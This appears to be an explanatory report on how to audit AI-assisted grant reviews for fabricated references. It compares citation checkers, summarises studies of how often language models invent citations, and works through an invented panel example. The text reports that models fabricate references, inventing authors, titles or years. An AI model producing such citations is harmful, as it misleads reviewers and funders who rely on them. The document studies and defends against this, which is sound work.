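The generated part contains 3,586 verified references and 2,500 false ones made by altering real entries. Of the false references, 1,000 have a changed title, which replaces a technical term, paraphrases the original or is a new title on the same subject. Another 1,000 have authors added, removed, altered or invented. The remaining 500 have a wrong venue, year or identifier.

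The checker works in stages:

1. A model that can read images extracts the details of each reference from the PDF.
2. The system compares the reference with those it has already verified, and accepts it at once if the similarity exceeds 0.92 on a scale where 1 is identical.
3. Otherwise it searches the web, opens the top results and asks a second model, Gemini 3 Flash, whether any of them matches.
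4. If none does, it looks in Google Scholar and publishers' records and asks again. A reference that fails here counts as fake.

The second model has to match the titles of academic works word for word, but can accept initials, shortened author lists, and a gap of up to two years between a preprint and the published version.

The shortcut in the second stage may be a weakness, because a reference that copies a verified one but adds an invented author could be similar enough to pass without a search.

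| Checker | Generated: false caught | Generated: real flagged | Real-world: false caught | Real-world: real flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 97% | 4% | 95% | 5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 0% | 78% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 14% | 75% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 94% | 75% | 26% |
| GPTZero | 72% | 17% | 72% | 47% |
| Qwen3-Next | 51% | 38% | 50% | 38% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 67% | 26% | 20% | 26% |
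| Llama 3.3 | 44% | 11% | 18% | 11% |

CiteAudit clearly did best on the real-world references, where it caught 444 of 467 false ones and wrongly flagged 149 real ones. The comparison favours it because it always searches, whereas Shi and colleagues found that commercial models did not reliably search even when told to.

Some of the other figures are odd. For Gemini, Qwen, Mixtral and Llama, the share of real references wrongly flagged differed by less than 0.05 percentage points between the two parts, though chance alone would normally produce differences of around one point. The rates for GPT-5.2, Claude and GPTZero differed by 30 to 68 points. Shi and colleagues describe the two sets of results as consistent and don't discuss either pattern, so someone should repeat the comparison before a funder relies on it.

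CiteAudit's results also depend on the model it uses. An earlier version, which used Qwen3-VL for its reasoning, supposedly caught all 467 false references but also flagged 100 real ones, according to The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences*. When Tong and colleagues ran the released system with two other models, it caught 361 of the 467 with GPT-5.6 Luna and only 222 with a smaller open-weight model. They did not repeat the test with Gemini 3 Flash, so the published result still lacks independent confirmation.

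A reference marked "false" in this test may still correspond to a real work. Tong and colleagues re-examined 423 of the 467 references and could trace 252 (60%) each to a single real work. In most of those, only the listed authors were wrong. An auditor who wants to count nonexistent works needs a separate category for these references.

### Ten models asked for references

CiteAudit tests whether a tool can recognise a false reference. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked how often models produce false references and whether an auditor could spot them without a database. The March 2026 audit covered ten models, mostly small or mid-sized, none of which could search.

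The prompts covered 101 topics in structural engineering, climate and environment, biomedicine, and AI. For each topic, Naser asked for either the most influential papers or the most significant recent advances. Naser required at least eight papers but told the models to cite only those they were confident existed. In another set of prompts, Naser supplied a list of papers and asked the model to choose five.

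The models produced 69,557 references. Software searched Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar and scored the best match from 0 to 100, with 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. Naser counted anything below 80 as hallucinated, but also tried a limit of 65:

| Model | Hallucinated, limit 80 | Hallucinated, limit 65 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5 nano | 23.3% | 17.8% |
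| DeepSeek V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

The second column is probably closer to the truth. Another model looked up 75 references that had scored between 65 and 79 and found that 71 were real. References in this range made up 58% of those Naser counted as hallucinated. The score can also miss fabrication, since a reference with the right title and year but entirely invented authors gets 80 points and passes.

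With the limit at 80, requests for recent work produced 74% hallucinated references, and requests for influential work produced 55%. Both rates are higher than nearly all the models' overall rates, presumably because the overall rates also include papers that the models picked from a supplied list. A reviewer that cites from memory has the harder task of producing references without a list. The rate also differed by subject, at 27% in AI and 50% in structural engineering.

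In Naser's test, ten models gave no references in 3,030 answers to prompts that explicitly forbade citations. Naser concludes that models fabricate references only when someone asks for them, but the result shows that the models followed the instruction not to cite. It is weak evidence of what they would do with a review form that doesn't mention references.

Naser tested three ways to detect false references:

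- *Agreement between models.* Only 16.5% of titles that a single model cited matched a real work, compared with 87.4% for titles from two models and 95.6% for three or more.
- *Repetition.* When a model gave a reference in only one of three identical runs, it was real 28.6% of the time. When it gave the reference at least twice, this rose to 88.9%.
- *Wording.* A program that saw only the text of each reference learned that hallucinated ones tended to have fewer authors and seldom used "et al." Given one real and one hallucinated reference, it ranked them correctly about 88% of the time, or 83% for models it had not seen in training.

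The first two methods work because correct citations of a real paper match each other, while invented ones vary. If Naser included answers based on the supplied lists, some of the agreement may have arisen because every model was choosing from the same real papers. Both methods also discard real but obscure works that only one model cites, such as a small trial that is important to one proposal. The wording program was trained on Naser's labels, so some of what it detects may be carelessly written references to real papers.

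### Newer tools and independent tests

Later tools look better in their developers' own tests. Using GPT-5.6 Luna, Tong and colleagues' CiteAnchor caught 378 of CiteAudit's 467 real-world false references and wrongly flagged 54 real ones. When they ran CiteAudit with the same model, it caught 361 and wrongly flagged 120. Li and colleagues' CiteTracer labelled as hallucinated 97.1% of 957 known false references from rejected conference papers. That test included no real references, so it couldn't measure false alarms, a limitation *Hallucination Detector* (2026) also notes in its own evaluation.

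Independent results are worse. In July 2026, Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, ran five tools on three documents with 104 references that they had checked by hand:

| Tool | Problematic references caught (of 33) | Real references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
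| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

Every tool flagged more than a quarter of the real references. Three documents are a small sample, but Hallucinator's results varied greatly with the references tested. It flagged 39% of real references here, but only 3% when Li and colleagues tested it on clean bibliographic entries. The real references in that test came straight from scholarly databases, so a search was almost bound to find them. In that test, Hallucinator also caught only 24% of the false references, many of which were wrong only in the venue, year or page number, which it doesn't judge. A funder should test a checker on references from its own reviews.

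### Why most flags may be wrong

Suppose a foundation's reviews contain 400 references, 20 of them fabricated. A checker that catches 95% of the fabricated references and wrongly flags 3% of the 380 real ones will flag 19 fabricated references and about 11 real ones. So 19 of its roughly 30 flags will be correct.

The share of correct flags falls quickly when fabrication is rarer:

| Fabricated among 400 | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
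|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 11 | 63% |
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 24% |
| 0 | 0 | 12 | 0% |

A funder with no fabricated references would still get a dozen false flags. If the false-alarm rate were 5%, the rate published for CiteAudit, instead of 3%, even the first case would produce about as many false alarms as correct flags. Kim and colleagues calculate that if 2% of references are false, about 16% of the flags from the best independent checker in their main test would be right. For the most aggressive checker, fewer than one in 35 flags would be right.

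False alarms are more common for recent papers because databases take time to list them and models may have finished training before they appeared. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of real papers in Kim and colleagues' main test, but 76% of papers from 2024 and 2025. Two Claude models with later training data showed no such rise.

Books, government reports, guidelines and web pages often have no entry in the databases that checkers search. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) designed HalluCiteChecker to run offline on a laptop, which keeps confidential proposals off other companies' servers. But the version that Badalova and Mayr tested used three databases that mainly cover computing, language technology and preprints, so it could easily flag a real trial from a geriatrics journal as fabricated. Non-English works are hard to match when a reviewer translates the title or spells the author's name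 differently from the catalogue. How often this happens is largely unknown, because *HALLMARK*'s main test uses English-language records from machine learning conferences.

A person therefore has to confirm each flag by searching under the original title, trying a national library or the issuing institution, and checking what any link opens. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of references in computing education research, counts a reference as hallucinated only if repeated manual searches find no matching publication and the reference contains verifiably fabricated information. This is a sensible standard, and anything less certain should stay "unresolved" in the audit.

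The checker in the example also missed one fabricated reference. Checking all 370 unflagged references by hand would take too long, but the auditor can check every reference that supports a decisive point in a review, whether or not the software flagged it.

### From a false reference to the decision

In a panel, a false reference can influence reviewers who never cite it. Take this invented record of the falls study, in which Reviewer A has made up "Harlow and Venn":

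| Stage | Author | Text | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | Reviewer A | "Single-group designs are standard (Harlow and Venn, 2019)." | Fund |
| Before discussion | Reviewer B | "Without a comparison group, the study can't answer its question." | Reject |
| Before discussion | Reviewer C | "I doubt that the design can show an effect." | Reject |
| After discussion | Reviewer B | "Harlow and Venn address my concern." | Fund |
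| After discussion | Reviewer C | "The literature supports this design." | Fund |
| Decision | Chair | "All reviewers consider the design consistent with established practice." | Fund |

A checker that reads only the decision will find no reference to check. The auditor has to find where "Harlow and Venn" first appears and trace the claim from there as well as the names, because Reviewer C and the chair repeat the claim without its source. The record of what each reviewer had seen shows that Reviewers B and C got the claim from Reviewer A.

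Naser's finding about agreement between models doesn't apply here, because B copied the reference from A. Agreement is some evidence that a paper exists when three models name it independently. If two reviewers had cited the paper before they saw each other's reviews, the auditor should check whether it appears in the proposal or the instructions, where both might have read it.

The auditor next checks whether the verdict stands without the reference. This can start on paper, by crossing out the reference and every statement that depends on it. In this record, that leaves B's objection unanswered, so the decision to fund is unsupported. If the panel had instead rejected the study for lack of a comparison group and cited an invented paper in passing, the rejection would stand and the funder would only need to correct the record.

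Stated reasons may not be what produced a verdict, so the auditor should also rerun the discussion if the same model versions are still available. Each run starts from the reviews written before the discussion, with A's review either unchanged, without the reference, or without both the reference and the claim. These are two sets of invented results, showing how many of 20 runs ended in funding:

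| A's review | Panel 1 | Panel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 17 | 17 |
| Claim without the reference | 5 | 16 |
| Neither | 4 | 4 |

Hardly anyone in Panel 1 accepted the claim without the reference, so the reference explains the result there. Panel 2 would have accepted the claim without any source, so removing fabricated references would not have protected that panel. If funding had been equally common in all three versions, neither the reference nor the claim would explain the result, and the auditor would have to look for another cause, perhaps A's favourable verdict.

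A rerun can show that a false reference changed the decision, but not that the decision was wrong, since a proposal may deserve funding for reasons the panel never gave. If the reference changed the decision, or if nobody can check because the supplier has withdrawn the model, someone who knows the field should reassess the disputed point.
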